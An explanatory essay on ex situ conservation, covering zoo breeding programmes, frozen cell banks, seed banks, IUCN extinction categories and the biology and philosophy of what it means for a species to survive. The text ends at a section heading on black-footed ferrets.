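# Zoos, frozen zoos and seed banks: what it means to preserve a species, or humanity, in diminished form

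## What ex situ conservation keeps and what it leaves behind

Ex situ conservation keeps organisms, or living material from them, outside their natural habitat. Zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens, seed banks and laboratories that freeze animal cells all do this. In situ conservation protects a species within its habitat, for instance by guarding a reserve or removing an invasive predator. Conservationists usually prefer in situ conservation where it is possible. *Plant Diversity Conservation Challenges and Prospects* (Breman, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2021) calls it the primary approach and treats ex situ collections as a back-up, needed because climate change, pollution and invasive species also affect protected areas.

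The boundary between in situ and ex situ conservation depends more on how much people control an organism's conditions than on where it lives. *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014), from the Species Survival Commission of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), describes ex situ individuals as having less space than they would naturally use, living apart from many natural ecological processes, and depending on some degree of human management. A herd in a closely managed enclosure can therefore count as ex situ inside its own historical range. A wild herd that rangers feed, treat for disease and shield from predators falls somewhere between the two. The definition also covers seeds, gametes (eggs and sperm) and living cell lines. For simplicity, the Commission uses the word "individual" for a live sample as well as for a whole organism,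 although saving a vial of gorilla cells is very different from saving a gorilla.

Large stores like these are about a century old. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov gathered crop seeds on expeditions across several continents and built one of the first great seed collections in Leningrad. Zoos began keeping systematic records later. The oldest international pedigree register on the current list of the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums (WAZA, 2026) is for Przewalski's horse and dates from 1959. According to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance (2025), the physician Kurt Benirschke began freezing living animal cells in San Diego in 1975, when nobody knew quite what they would be good for. Revive & Restore's *Frozen Zoo* gives the year as 1972. Coordinated regional breeding programmes followed in the 1980s. Zoos worldwide adopted ex situ conservation as their mission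 in 1993, and the European Union made it a public duty of European zoos in 1999 (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026, *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*).

### Living populations

A breeding programme keeps whole, living animals, usually spread across many zoos that each hold a few, and a coordinator manages them as a single population. The coordinator's main tool is the studbook, a register of every animal of the species in human care. According to WAZA's *International Studbooks*, it gives each animal a number and records its sex, birth date, parents, birthplace, transfers and cause of death. The coordinator can use this pedigree to work out which animals are closely related and which carry ancestry that is rare in the population.

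In North America, the Association of Zoos and Aquariums (AZA) runs Species Survival Plans. According to AZA's *Species Survival Plan® Programs*, each has a studbook and a Breeding and Transfer Plan that lists the pairs to breed and the animals to move. Zoos do not always carry out these recommendations. By AZA's count, they fulfilled 17% of the 30 breeding recommendations in the 2014 plan for Asian elephants and 62% of the 16 in the 2023 plan. The 2026 plan lists 11 transfers and 22 pairs to breed at ten facilities.

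Regional programmes overlap, so no single figure gives the total size of ex situ conservation. WAZA lists more than 130 active international studbooks, covering over 140 species and subspecies. The European Association of Zoos and Aquaria had 509 breeding programmes at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. AZA's *Species Survival Plan Programs* lists nearly 500 plans in January 2021, but by 2024 AZA had nearly 300. By comparison, the IUCN has recommended ex situ action for more than 2,700 animal species, according to Meireles and colleagues. Most existing populations are small. In 2023, 79% of the North American mammal populations that Meireles and colleagues examined, and 63% of the European ones, had fewer than 150 living animals.

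The IUCN Species Survival Commission lists several uses for such a population. Keepers can raise young animals past the age at which most of them would die in the wild, then release them to strengthen a weak population. Researchers can study a disease or train field staff. A captive group can also guard against extinction while a threat in the wild persists, and later supply animals for release. The Commission counts a population as conservation only if conservation is its primary aim, and many zoo animals would not qualify. Of the 102 new programmes that EAZA set up in the first cycle of its current system, four in five have a direct conservation role.

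### Frozen cells and gametes

A frozen zoo stores cells instead of live animals. Technicians take a small piece of tissue, often skin, grow cells from it in a dish, and store the cells in tanks of liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C, which nearly stops their chemistry. Thawed cells can start dividing again. The same tanks also hold sperm, eggs and embryos.

The largest collection is Benirschke's, which is still in San Diego. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Frozen Zoo* lists over 11,500 cell lines from more than 1,300 species and subspecies, and over 2,300 gametes from more than 470. Each cell line comes from a different individual, so the freezers hold cells from almost twice as many animals as live in the organisation's two parks. But the collection averages fewer than nine individuals per species across the 1,337 species that the Alliance reported in 2025.

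So far, scientists have used the cells mostly for research, including dozens of reference genomes and studies of extinction risk and susceptibility to COVID-19. The collection is also meant as genetic insurance, and laboratories have cloned black-footed ferrets and Przewalski's horses from cells frozen decades earlier.

A frozen sample is more useful when researchers know which animal it came from. Most zoo records for living animals are in a shared database run by the non-profit Species360. More than 1,400 zoos, aquariums and wildlife organisations contribute to it, according to IUCN's *Species360*. Its total of more than 10 million animals counts records rather than animals now alive. Species360 and San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance plan to link these records to the frozen samples, so that a researcher could trace a cell line to an animal's health and care history.

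### Dried seeds

A seed is easier to grow into a whole organism than a stored cell is. It already contains an embryo and a food supply, so it needs only suitable conditions to germinate, with no surrogate mother or cloning laboratory. Seed banks slow the decay of seeds by drying and cooling them. Hasnath (2025), in *Seed bank in England marks 25 years of preserving plant diversity*, describes the process at the Millennium Seed Bank, which belongs to the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew. Staff dry incoming seeds for about three months in air at 15 °C and 15% humidity, clean them largely by hand, germinate a sample to check that the batch is alive, and store the rest at −20 °C in sealed jars and foil packets. The bank holds about 2.5 billion seeds from around 40,000 wild species and works with 279 partner organisations.

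Other institutions hold most crop seeds. *The Third Report on the State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources* (2025), from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, puts the total at over 5.9 million accessions. An accession is one sample, which in a wild-seed bank usually means material from one population on one occasion. Over 850 national genebanks in 116 countries hold 84% of the total, and regional and international genebanks hold the rest. The total somewhat overstates how much distinct material the collections contain, because only about 37% of the holdings are unique. Some of that duplication is deliberate, since about 41% of accessions have a safety copy elsewhere, many in the Svalbard vault in Norway.

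Crop collections exist mainly to let breeders draw on old varieties and wild relatives for traits such as drought tolerance or pest resistance. The stated purpose of wild plant collections is replanting. Elinor Breman, who leads seed conservation research at Kew, told Hasnath that the bank is "not meant to be the end resting place for those seeds".

### Founders, gene diversity and effective population size

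The number of animals or seeds in a collection is a poor guide to how much of a species' genetic variation it contains. Geneticists start with the founders, the wild-caught individuals from which a captive population descends. Apart from rare new mutations, every gene variant in the population came from a founder. Gene diversity is the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, are different variants. Managers usually express it as a percentage of its value in the wild source population.

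Breeding then erodes genetic variation. Each parent passes on only half its genes to any one offspring, and a variant that happens not to reach the next generation is lost for good. On average, a population loses a fraction 1/(2Ne) of its remaining gene diversity in each generation, where a generation is the average age of parents when their young are born. Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, every adult has an equal chance of becoming a parent.

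Take a herd of antelope with ten unrelated founders. Ten animals carry twenty copies of each gene, so the herd starts with about 1 − 1/20, or 95%, of the gene diversity in the wild. Suppose it later settles at 40 adults, and that four males sire all the calves of 36 females. The standard formula for an unequal sex ratio is

Ne = 4 × males × females / (males + females),

which here gives 4 × 4 × 36 / 40, or 14.4. The herd of 40 is losing variation at the rate of an ideal herd of about 14. That is some 3.5% per generation, and after ten generations it retains 70% of the gene diversity it had when it reached 40. With 20 breeding males and 20 breeding females, Ne would be 40 and the herd would retain 88%.

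This is why studbook coordinators move a particular male across a continent. It also explains much of the appeal of freezing. A cell line in liquid nitrogen passes through no generations, so it loses no genetic variation to chance, however long it stays there.

The number of founders needed varies greatly between species. Breman and colleagues cite work on two rare plants in a Florida garden. Fifteen Key thatch palms can hold as much as 83% of a population's genetic diversity, while thirty sinkhole cycads hold only about 35% of their species' diversity. A garden might need more than 205 cycads to reach 77%.

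### What can survive separately

Ex situ conservation for insurance, research or release assumes that the species still lives in the wild or will again. The IUCN Species Survival Commission accepts that this will sometimes be false. Even under optimistic climate scenarios, it expects that a growing share of species, including polar and mountain species and reef corals, may have little chance of lasting in the wild. These species could end up surviving only in ex situ collections. In *Captive for Life*, a chapter on animals that survive only through captive breeding, the legal scholar Irus Braverman (2014) asks whether there are fates worse than death, and whether captivity is one of them.

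It is hard to answer her while "the species" refers to at least six things at once, each of which can survive or disappear independently of the others. The same six come up in preserving a people or humanity as a whole.

- Lineage is unbroken descent, together with the genetic variation that descent carries. A freezer can preserve it with no living animal anywhere.
- Numbers means enough living individuals to replace those that die and to get through a run of bad years. A population can be numerous and still genetically poor, if it comes from a handful of founders.
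- Welfare is how well life goes for each individual, in its health and in its experience.
- Freedom is the room an individual has to move about, choose a mate and act on its own account. A healthy, well-fed animal may have very little of it.
- Culture is whatever members of a group learn from one another and do not inherit through genes, such as a migration route, a song or, among humans, a language. A vial of cells contains none.
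- Self-government is the power of a group to settle its own affairs. It applies in full only to people, who may keep their language and their numbers while another government decides where they live. The nearest thing among animals is a population whose breeding and movements no manager controls.

The welfare of individual animals and the future of their population can conflict, even in a well-run zoo. Husbandry has improved so much that most zoo animals now probably outlive their wild counterparts. But long-lived animals fill the available places, and zoos have responded with contraception, castration and separation of the sexes. Meireles and colleagues followed 774 mammal populations from 1970 to 2023 and found them ageing, with fewer young and fewer breeding females. Breeding females had declined in 76% of the high-priority populations in North America and 79% of those in Europe. Long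 life is only a rough sign of welfare, but here a gain for individuals has somewhat weakened the population's prospects. The IUCN Species Survival Commission, by contrast, requires that an ex situ programme primarily benefit a population, species or ecosystem rather than individual animals.

Two terms describe the resulting diminished states. Archival survival is survival only as cells, seeds, records or data from which someone might restore living individuals or practices. Examples are a plant that exists only in a seed bank and a language that exists only in recordings and a dictionary. Archival survival can preserve a lineage or a record of a culture, but while it lasts there is nobody whose life could go well or badly. Reservation survival is the survival of a living population within limits set by a more powerful party. A captive herd survives this way, and a people confined to a fraction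 of its former land may too. The population may be large and fare well, and its culture may persist, but the limits restrict the population's freedom and the more powerful party has the final say.

In either state, the population depends on a custodian, the person, institution or power whose continued care keeps it in existence. The custodian of an archive has to keep the tanks full and eventually choose to thaw what is stored in them. The inhabitants of a reservation can carry on their own daily lives, but only as long as the custodian leaves them the space.

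## When a species counts as surviving

The IUCN Red List of Threatened Species is the usual authority on whether a species still exists. It covered 172,620 species by October 2025, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). Assessors place each species in a category of extinction risk, from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered and Extinct in the Wild to Extinct.

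### The two extinct categories

Under the IUCN standard in use since 2001, a species is Extinct (EX) when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Assessors can presume this once exhaustive surveys have found no individuals. The surveys must cover known and expected habitat throughout the historic range, at the right times of day and year, and over a period that suits the species' life cycle and form. A species is Extinct in the Wild (EW) when its only known survivors are cultivated plants, captive animals or naturalised populations living far from where the species used to occur. Assessors apply the same survey rule to this category.

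A single living individual keeps a species out of the EX category. Smith, Abeli and colleagues, in *Extinct in the Wild* (2023), give the example of Lonesome George, the last known Pinta giant tortoise. He lived in captivity from 1972 until his death in 2012, and his species did not count as extinct during that time, although he had no mate of his own kind.

Assessors are slow to use either category, for good reason. The 2019 edition of IUCN's *Red List Guidelines*, the manual for applying the standard, warns against the "Romeo Error", in which people give up on a species that is still alive and withdraw the money and protection it needs. Ornithologists had believed the Cebu flowerpecker, a small Philippine bird, extinct for at least 40 years before it was rediscovered in 1992. But caution also makes extinction rates look lower than they are. Smith and colleagues found a median gap of 11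 years between the last sighting of a species in the wild and its first listing as EW.

Under the 2019 guidelines, even a free-roaming species counts as captive, and therefore EW, if its only populations depend on intensive management of individual animals. This helps to explain the status of the milu, or Père David's deer. According to Smith and colleagues, the milu is still EW although over 9,000 live across its native range in China, in varying degrees of wildness.

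IUCN has a second system, the Green Status of Species, which measures recovery. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) explains that it compares a species with an earlier baseline and estimates how much conservation has helped. Assessors divide the range into units and rate the species in each as absent, present, viable or functional. "Functional" means numerous enough to play its part in the ecosystem. They combine the ratings into a score between 0% and 100%. An EW species is absent from every unit, so it scores 0%, however many animals live in zoos. A breeding programme can raise the score only by putting a population back into the range.

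### Seeds in jars and cells in liquid nitrogen

Before 2019, a plant that survived only in a seed bank counted as Extinct. Dalrymple and Abeli (2019), in *Ex situ seed banks and the IUCN Red List*, objected that this was inconsistent in two ways. A species was classed as Extinct in the Wild if its last plants grew in a botanic garden, but as Extinct if the garden had only stored its seeds. The Red List guidelines also already recognised seeds in the soil as "immature individuals", which could keep a species from being classed as Extinct after every grown plant had died, but seeds lost that status once they were collected and stored.

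Dalrymple and Abeli argued for equal treatment because a seed keeps the plant's genetic material, sometimes for a very long time, and germinates by itself when conditions are right. Officially declaring a species extinct also has a practical effect, because the species drops out of the frameworks that direct conservation work. Botanists declared *Bromus bromoideus*, a Belgian grass, extinct around 1930 and largely forgot about it until somebody found its seeds in a collection. Growers raised new plants from them, and the grass is now classed as extinct in the wild (EW). Dalrymple and Abeli found eight species on the global list of extinct plants that their proposal would move to EW.

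IUCN's Red List Committee accepted the recommendation within six months (Dalrymple, 2019, *Extinct, or ‘just’ extinct in the wild?*). Since August 2019, the guidelines have allowed EW for a plant or fungus that exists only as "viable propagules (e.g. seeds or spores) in adequate storage facilities". There must also be effective methods for growing the propagules into organisms that reproduce, and for restoring the species to its habitat. Dalrymple expected assessors to have trouble deciding which facilities are adequate, and suggested the Millennium Seed Bank's standards as a minimum. The definition in the standard did not change. Akçakaya and colleagues explain that IUCN has left the categories alone since 2001 to keep assessments comparable, and makes most of its adjustments in the guidelines.

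The seed rule has no counterpart for animals, so an animal species that exists only as frozen cells falls under the general definition and is Extinct once its last individual has died. For example, field workers caught the last known po'ouli, a Hawaiian forest bird, in September 2004, and it died in captivity 78 days later. San Diego's frozen zoo has living cells from that bird, but IUCN moved the species to Extinct in 2019. A vial of cells does not count as an individual for the Red List, although the IUCN Species Survival Commission may call it one.

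This difference has a reasonable basis, since a seed can grow without the laboratory and surrogate mother that a skin cell needs. But the 2019 rule for seeds requires a working method for restoring a population from them, so it already depends partly on human skill. If laboratories could reliably produce enough animals from frozen cells to restore a population, excluding animals would be hard to justify.

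### Ninety-five species kept in human care

The Red List assesses only wild populations, so a listing as Extinct in the Wild does not show whether the captive population is thriving or about to collapse. Species in the category do not count as "threatened", which IUCN reserves for the three categories below it. Akçakaya and colleagues say IUCN could change this fairly quickly.

Smith and colleagues tried to fill the gap by tracing every species that had survived only in human care at some time since 1950. They started from the 84 species listed as EW in version 2022-2 of the Red List, up from the 73 that IUCN (2020) had counted in version 2019-2. Ten of the 84 listings looked wrong. Two species had died out without ever being in human care, three had probably never left the wild, three were other names for species still living in the wild, and the status of two was unknown. The researchers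 then added 21 species that had been through human care since 1950 and had then returned to the wild or died out.

The total was 95 species, of which 52 were animals and 43 were plants. In 2022, 72 of them still survived only in human care, 12 had wild populations again, and 11 were extinct. The official count of species that are Extinct in the Wild contains errors, but it is probably still too low. Another 58 species were listed as Critically Endangered with the tag "Possibly Extinct in the Wild".

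Most of the captive populations started small. Geneticists recommend starting with at least 30 to 50 individuals to capture a fair share of a wild population's genetic variation. Of the 13 extinct-in-the-wild animals with known starting numbers, eight began with fewer than 30. The Alagoas curassow, a Brazilian bird, descends from three birds. At least seven of the plants come from a single individual, including the toromiro tree of Easter Island.

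They have mostly stayed small as well. Smith and colleagues found population figures for 30 of the animals. Only six had more than 1,500 individuals, and half had fewer than 500. Biologists often compare such figures with a minimum viable population, the smallest population that has a given chance of lasting for a given time. The result depends heavily on the chance and the period they choose. Smith and colleagues cite three reviews:

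| Standard | Species covered | Median minimum viable population |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of lasting 100 years | 1,198 animals and plants | 1,377 |
| 99% chance of lasting 40 generations | 212 animals and plants | 4,169 |
| 99% chance of lasting 40 generations | 102 vertebrates | 5,816 |

Estimates for individual species vary widely around these medians, so a population of 1,000 is not necessarily doomed. Geneticists commonly recommend an effective population size (Ne) of at least 500 for a population that can receive no newcomers from the wild, and some argue for 1,000. In captive populations of threatened animals, Ne averages about 0.26 of the head count, so an Ne of 500 requires just over 1,900 animals (500 / 0.26). Four in five EW animal species have populations smaller than that.

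The number of institutions holding a species matters as well as the number of individuals. Most EW animal species live in four or fewer institutions. The median for EW plants is eight, but six plant species are in only one. A single disease outbreak can wipe out a species held in so few places. The freshwater snail *Aylacostoma stigmaticum* died out in 2011 when a disease, probably a virus, spread through the facilities that kept it. Spreading a species across institutions is of limited use, though, if nobody monitors the whole population. The Catarina pupfish, whose native spring in Mexico had dried up, was scattered among several holders, which probably made it harder to see how serious its decline was in 2013. The last one died in 2014. At least eight EW animal species live in more than one region of the world, but none has a global management programme.

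Seed banks could protect many plants that are extinct in the wild, with little risk. Smith and colleagues modelled 35 of these plants and predicted that 31 have seeds that can survive drying. Yet only 11 of the 39 plants that are extinct in the wild were in a dedicated seed bank. Most depend on living specimens in gardens, which often hold just one or a few of each species.

The 12 species that went back to the wild show that a species can return from very few founders. Hunting and habitat loss had eliminated the European bison from the wild by 1927. Today's European bison descend from 12 founders. Releases began in 1952, and the species has recovered to Near Threatened. Black-footed ferrets came back from seven founders, and a small Hawaiian tree, *Hibiscadelphus giffardianus*, came back from one. Only one wild tree was ever known, and botanists collected its seeds before it died in 1930.

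Conservationists have tried to release 22 of the 33 animal species that are extinct in the wild, but only 9 of the 39 plant species. A collector took 17 Socorro doves from their Mexican island in 1925, and their descendants have lived in aviaries for about a century, or roughly 37 generations. Smith and colleagues think human care can postpone extinction, but doubt that it can do so indefinitely.

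### The sihek on Palmyra Atoll

Whether a species counts as surviving can depend on the meaning of "range", as it does for the sihek, or Guam kingfisher. Brown tree snakes reached Guam by accident and preyed heavily on its forest birds. Biologists took 29 sihek into care, and the last sighting in the wild was in 1988, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Endangered birds return to the wild at Palmyra Atoll* (2025). Control work has reduced the number of snakes but has not eliminated them, Smithsonian magazine reports, and *Addressing Threats and Ecosystem Intactness to Enable Action* places the sihek among the species whose threats cannot be dealt with in their native range.

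So conservationists released the birds on Palmyra Atoll, which is nearly 6,000 km east of Guam and has no brown tree snakes. In September 2024, U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Extinct in the Wild Sihek Released on Palmyra Atoll* (2024) announced that six sihek were living free there, and three more soon followed. According to The Nature Conservancy, the birds have since laid eggs, and the project aims to establish ten breeding pairs. In 2025 the programme postponed the next transfer until 2026 to build up the captive population first, according to Cincinnati Zoo's *First Sihek, aka Guam Kingfisher, Chick of 2025 Hatches* (2025). In September 2026, The Nature Conservancy still reported nine birds living free.

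Nine birds are too few to settle the sihek's status. But even a self-sustaining population on Palmyra might not change it, because the wording of the EW definition includes species that survive only as a naturalised population well outside their past range. The kunimasu, a Japanese trout, has already been classed as EW on this basis. It vanished from its native lake, but fishery managers had released it into another lake, where biologists found it 70 years later. Smith and colleagues call this an essentially wild state.

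The Guam rail also disappeared from Guam because of the snakes, and conservationists released captive-bred rails on Cocos Island, just off Guam's coast. That population now sustains itself, and IUCN moved the species to Critically Endangered in 2019. A sihek on Palmyra finds its own food, picks its own mate and faces natural selection, much as a rail on Cocos does, but it lives far from Guam. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service still intends to return the sihek to Guam once the snakes are under sufficient control.

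### Three views of what must continue

IUCN's two categories reflect different ideas of survival. A species is not Extinct (EX) if one member of its line is alive anywhere. To avoid being classed as Extinct in the Wild (EW), it must also live in or near its old range without constant help. Philosophers and biologists have defended versions of both ideas, along with a third that defines a species by its characteristics.

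**Lineage.** The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is a particular thing, not a class of similar things. A horse belongs to its species roughly as a cell belongs to a body. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). Anything with the right atomic number is gold, wherever it came from, but a species starts at a certain time and place, can change a great deal, and ends. Hull argued that if evolution produced an animal identical to an extinct pterodactyl, it would still be a new species because it would have different ancestors.

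The best evidence for the lineage view is evolution. Members of a species vary, and their descendants can lose almost any trait, so no fixed list of traits identifies all members of the species and only them. But descent alone can be too weak a test of survival. The last aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died in Poland in 1627. Over a billion cattle are alive today, all descended from aurochs, yet few people would conclude that the aurochs has survived. A defender of the lineage view can answer that cattle are a separate branch and that the wild branch died. That answer requires a way to tell when a captive branch has become separate, which ancestry alone does not provide.

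Two kinds of goatsbeard, a plant related to the dandelion, have each arisen several times in the north-western United States in the last century from crosses between imported European species. If Hull is right, botanists are wrong to treat each kind as a single species despite its separate origins.

**Kind.** On the older view, a species is a kind, and anything with the right characteristics belongs to it, whether those are visible traits or something in the genome. Michael Devitt defended a modern version in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008), in which the essence of a species is at least partly an internal and largely genetic property of its members. This fits how biologists often work. When they set out to save the red wolf in the 1970s, many of the remaining animals were hybrids with coyotes. The team collected 400 canids and chose 14 that it believed to be pure red wolves.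 Nobody had pedigrees for wild animals, so the team had to choose by the animals' characteristics.

The view also implies that extinction is reversible, since a good enough copy would belong to the species. But it is hard to decide how close the copy must be. No species has a single genome, and any limit on the permitted variation looks arbitrary. Ordinary evolution will eventually carry a population past that limit, and the species would then have gone extinct even if every death had been ordinary.

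**Way of life in a place.** The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III held that a species cannot be separated from the place where it lives. He agreed that species are historical lines of descent, but in *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985) he argued that people ought to preserve the continuing process that forms a species, in which animals compete, adapt and fill a role among other species. A zoo can keep the products of that process but cannot keep it going.

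Rolston's view explains why many people see keeping tigers in cages as a poor way to save them. Its weakness is that places change. Species moved thousands of kilometres as ice sheets advanced and retreated, and a warming climate is moving them again. If a species still counts as surviving when it follows its habitat north, it is unclear why the sihek would not count as surviving on Palmyra. A strict version of the view would also mean that the European bison went extinct in 1927 and that the animals released in 1952 were something else. More plausibly, zoos kept the species alive while its way of life was interrupted.

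### A ladder of cases

The table applies the three views to seven cases, from a herd in the wild to an imitation of a lost species.

| Case | Lineage | Kind | Way of life in a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wild herd that rangers feed and protect | Survives | Survives | Survives in part |
| A zoo population | Survives | Survives, unless it changes too much | Interrupted |
| Two last females | Survives until they die | Survives until they die | Over, unless someone can rebuild the population |
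| Stored seeds | Survives | Survives | Interrupted |
| Frozen cells | Disputed | The genome survives, the living form does not | Interrupted at best |
| A genome on disk | Over, on the usual reading | No members, but could have them again | Over |
| An edited relative | Over | Over, unless a few traits are enough | Over, though the relative might take on the old role |

All three views accept the managed herd, although a follower of Rolston would be less satisfied the more the rangers intervene. The first real disagreement is over the zoo population, the form in which most animals classed as extinct in the wild survive. Hull and Rolston need not contradict each other, because Hull was asking what makes a population the same species over time, while Rolston was asking what people have a duty to protect. Someone can consistently hold that the Socorro doves in aviaries are the same species that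 collectors found in 1925 and that most of what was worth protecting about the species is missing.

Calling the zoo case an interruption assumes that the way of life can start again. There is a plan to return the sihek to Guam. There is no similar plan for seven *Brugmansia* species, South American shrubs that Smith and colleagues list as extinct in the wild. Nobody knows where they used to grow wild, so nobody would know where to replant them.

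A species whose last two members are female is not extinct by any of IUCN's definitions, but it may have no future. In 2009 conservationists caught three Christmas Island whiptail-skinks to start a breeding programme, and all three were female. The last known member of the species died in 2014. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) make some allowance for this problem in forecasts. Extinction normally means a population of zero, but a model that tracks only females should treat one remaining female as extinction, and modellers may set the threshold higher where small numbers or a skewed sex ratio would prevent recovery.

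However, a species can sometimes persist with only one sex. Every known Wood's cycad is a male descended from offshoots of one South African plant, and gardeners have kept the species alive for over a century. Most animals cannot be propagated this way outside a laboratory, so scientists are trying to make embryos for the northern white rhinoceros, which is down to two females.

People who agree that a species survives through its lineage can still disagree about seeds and frozen cells. A seed is already a member of the next generation. A skin cell also descends without a break from its animal's first cell, but in nature that line ends when the animal dies. Cloning can continue the line by producing a new animal from the cell. If a species survives for as long as cloning from its cells is possible, then whether it is extinct today depends on what laboratories can do, or will one day be able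 to do. If it does not survive as frozen cells, then a successful clone would revive the species after a gap, which Hull's comparison with the life of an individual seems to rule out. Seeds avoid most of this problem because they need little help to grow.

A genome on disk contains no living material. On the kind view, the species has no members while it exists only as data, but someone might make new ones. On the usual lineage view, the lineage has ended. One possible reply is that a restored genome would be copied from the original, and copying DNA is how descent normally works, whereas Hull's second pterodactyl resembled the first by coincidence. If copying through a computer also counts as descent, the lineage could continue through a file. This seems a stretch, since a sequence omits the egg, the womb and everything else that a living parent supplies. But the objection is then that too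 little was passed on, which is a matter of degree.

In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, presented three pups as dire wolves, large American predators that died out around the end of the last ice age. To produce them, its scientists read DNA from dire wolf fossils and made 20 edits in 14 genes of grey wolf cells. They then cloned the edited cells and used dogs as surrogate mothers.

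The pups are grey wolves by descent, and also by the genetic version of the kind view. Colossal estimated that grey wolf and dire wolf genomes are about 99.5% similar. In a genome of some 2.4 billion letters, that leaves around 12 million differences, and the pups have only 20 edits. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, defended calling them dire wolves by arguing that biologists can define a species by its appearance, though she later described them as grey wolves with 20 edits. The argument from appearance is also weak, because nobody today has seen a living dire wolf.

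If a laboratory made all 12 million edits, Hull would still have to call the result an altered grey wolf, unless he accepted that descent can pass through data. Someone who defines species by their genomes would have to call it a dire wolf. A follower of Rolston would ask where it would live and what it would hunt, since much of the large prey of the dire wolf's time is also extinct.

Conservation bodies call animals produced by de-extinction projects proxies, meaning substitutes for an extinct form in some respect, which avoids the question of identity. IUCN's specialist group on canids concluded that Colossal's pups did not qualify as proxies. EAZA (2024) does not endorse using zoo animals or their samples for de-extinction, or support its members in displaying the resulting animals. In a background paper, EAZA argues that de-extinction is not a viable conservation tool unless it is part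 of a wider recovery plan that addresses the original causes of extinction.

A living species can serve as a proxy for an extinct one without gene editing. Santa Fe Island in the Galápagos lost its own species of giant tortoise. Since 2015, conservationists have released tortoises there from Española, another island in the group, to fill the lost species' role in the ecosystem. The Santa Fe tortoise is still extinct, because the released animals belong to a different species.

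## Frozen cells: what a frozen zoo can bring back

Whether a frozen zoo can bring an animal back depends on the kind of cells it has stored. Sperm, eggs and embryos are already part of ordinary reproduction, but most frozen material is body cells, usually from skin. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance stores body cells from nearly three times as many species and subspecies as it does sperm or eggs. Bringing back most species in the collection would therefore require cloning or a newer method that turns body cells into eggs and sperm.

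### From a skin sample to a cell line

A cell line usually starts as a few millimetres of skin, which a vet takes during a routine examination or soon after an animal's death. A technician cuts the skin into fragments and keeps them in a warm nutrient solution. Over days or weeks, fibroblasts (cells that build connective tissue) crawl out of the fragments and divide until they cover the dish. The technician loosens them with an enzyme, spreads them over several new dishes, and repeats this until there are millions of cells.

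Freezing cells without protection kills most of them, because ice crystals tear their membranes and the remaining liquid becomes too salty. Technicians therefore mix the cells with a cryoprotectant, commonly the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide, which enters the cells and limits how much ice forms. They cool the vials by about 1 °C a minute, slowly enough for water to leave the cells before it freezes, and then move them into liquid nitrogen. To revive the cells, they warm a vial quickly, wash out the cryoprotectant and return the cells to a dish.

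The method varies between animals. For about two decades the San Diego laboratory could bank only mammal cells, according to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *The Frozen Zoo* (2025). A painted stork and a rattlesnake supplied its first bird and reptile cells between 1993 and 2003, and frog and fish cells followed after 2004. Amphibians are still difficult because only internal organs from dead animals have consistently produced cell cultures, according to Novak, Brand and colleagues' *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (2025). A collector therefore cannot simply take a skin sample from a wild frog and let it go.

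### Four routes from the freezer to a live animal

| Route | What the freezer must hold | Live young so far | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial insemination | Sperm | Many mammals and birds | Needs a fertile living female |
| In vitro fertilisation (IVF) and embryo transfer | Sperm and eggs, or embryos | People, livestock and some wild mammals | No rhinoceros calf yet; large, yolky eggs do not freeze well |
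| Cloning by nuclear transfer | Body cells | Mammals, fish and amphibians | Birds and reptiles; frogs from adult cells |
| Eggs or sperm from stem cells | Body cells | Mice | All other species |

Artificial insemination is the simplest method. About 140 black-footed ferrets have been born this way, some from sperm frozen for 10 to 20 years, according to *Evolving conservation* (vonHoldt, James and colleagues, 2026). But frozen sperm preserves genes only from the males it was collected from. IVF can preserve females' genes too. An embryologist fertilises an egg in a dish, often by injecting a single sperm, grows the embryo for several days, and then freezes it or places it in a womb.

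Cloning by nuclear transfer can use a skin cell. A technician draws the chromosomes out of an unfertilised egg with a fine glass needle and inserts a thawed body cell or its nucleus. An electric pulse can fuse the body cell with the egg and start the egg dividing. Substances in the egg then reset the donor's DNA, switching off the genes that make a cell a skin cell and switching on those an embryo needs. In mammals, a surrogate mother carries any embryo that develops far enough.

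Resetting is often incomplete, which is one reason most cloned embryos fail. On average, fewer than 3% of transferred embryos become live young, according to Novak and colleagues. They found 56 species and subspecies in which cloning had produced a live birth or hatching. Researchers had cloned only 15 of these for conservation, all mammals, and those projects had produced 38 adult clones.

Early failures attracted a lot of attention. The first clone of an endangered species, a wild ox called a gaur, was born in 2001 and died two days later. In 2003 Spanish scientists cloned the bucardo, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the kid had deformed lungs and lived only a few minutes. Novak and colleagues blame the slow progress since then mainly on a lack of money, because most conservation projects stopped after one pregnancy or birth. Several of them work on the ferret and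 horse clones described below, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But work on farm animals supports it, since better control of the resetting step raised the success rate in cattle from 7% to almost 24%.

More money alone will not make cloning work in every animal. Frogs were the first animals to be cloned, in 1957, yet nobody has raised a healthy adult frog from an adult frog's cell. Tadpole cells do work, but embryos made from adult cells usually stop developing early. Nuclear transfer does not yet work in birds or reptiles either. A bird's egg cell is the whole yolk, which is too large and fragile for the usual procedure, and the hen adds the white and shell afterwards. San Diego's cells from the last po'ouli therefore cannot be used to bring the bird back at present.

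The fourth route begins by returning body cells to an embryo-like state. These induced pluripotent stem cells can in principle become any tissue, including eggs and sperm. By early 2025 the method had produced live young only in mice. It would have a large advantage over cloning, which copies one animal at a time, because eggs and sperm from a dozen cell lines could combine in many new ways, as in normal breeding, and produce offspring of both sexes.

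### Willa and the black-footed ferrets

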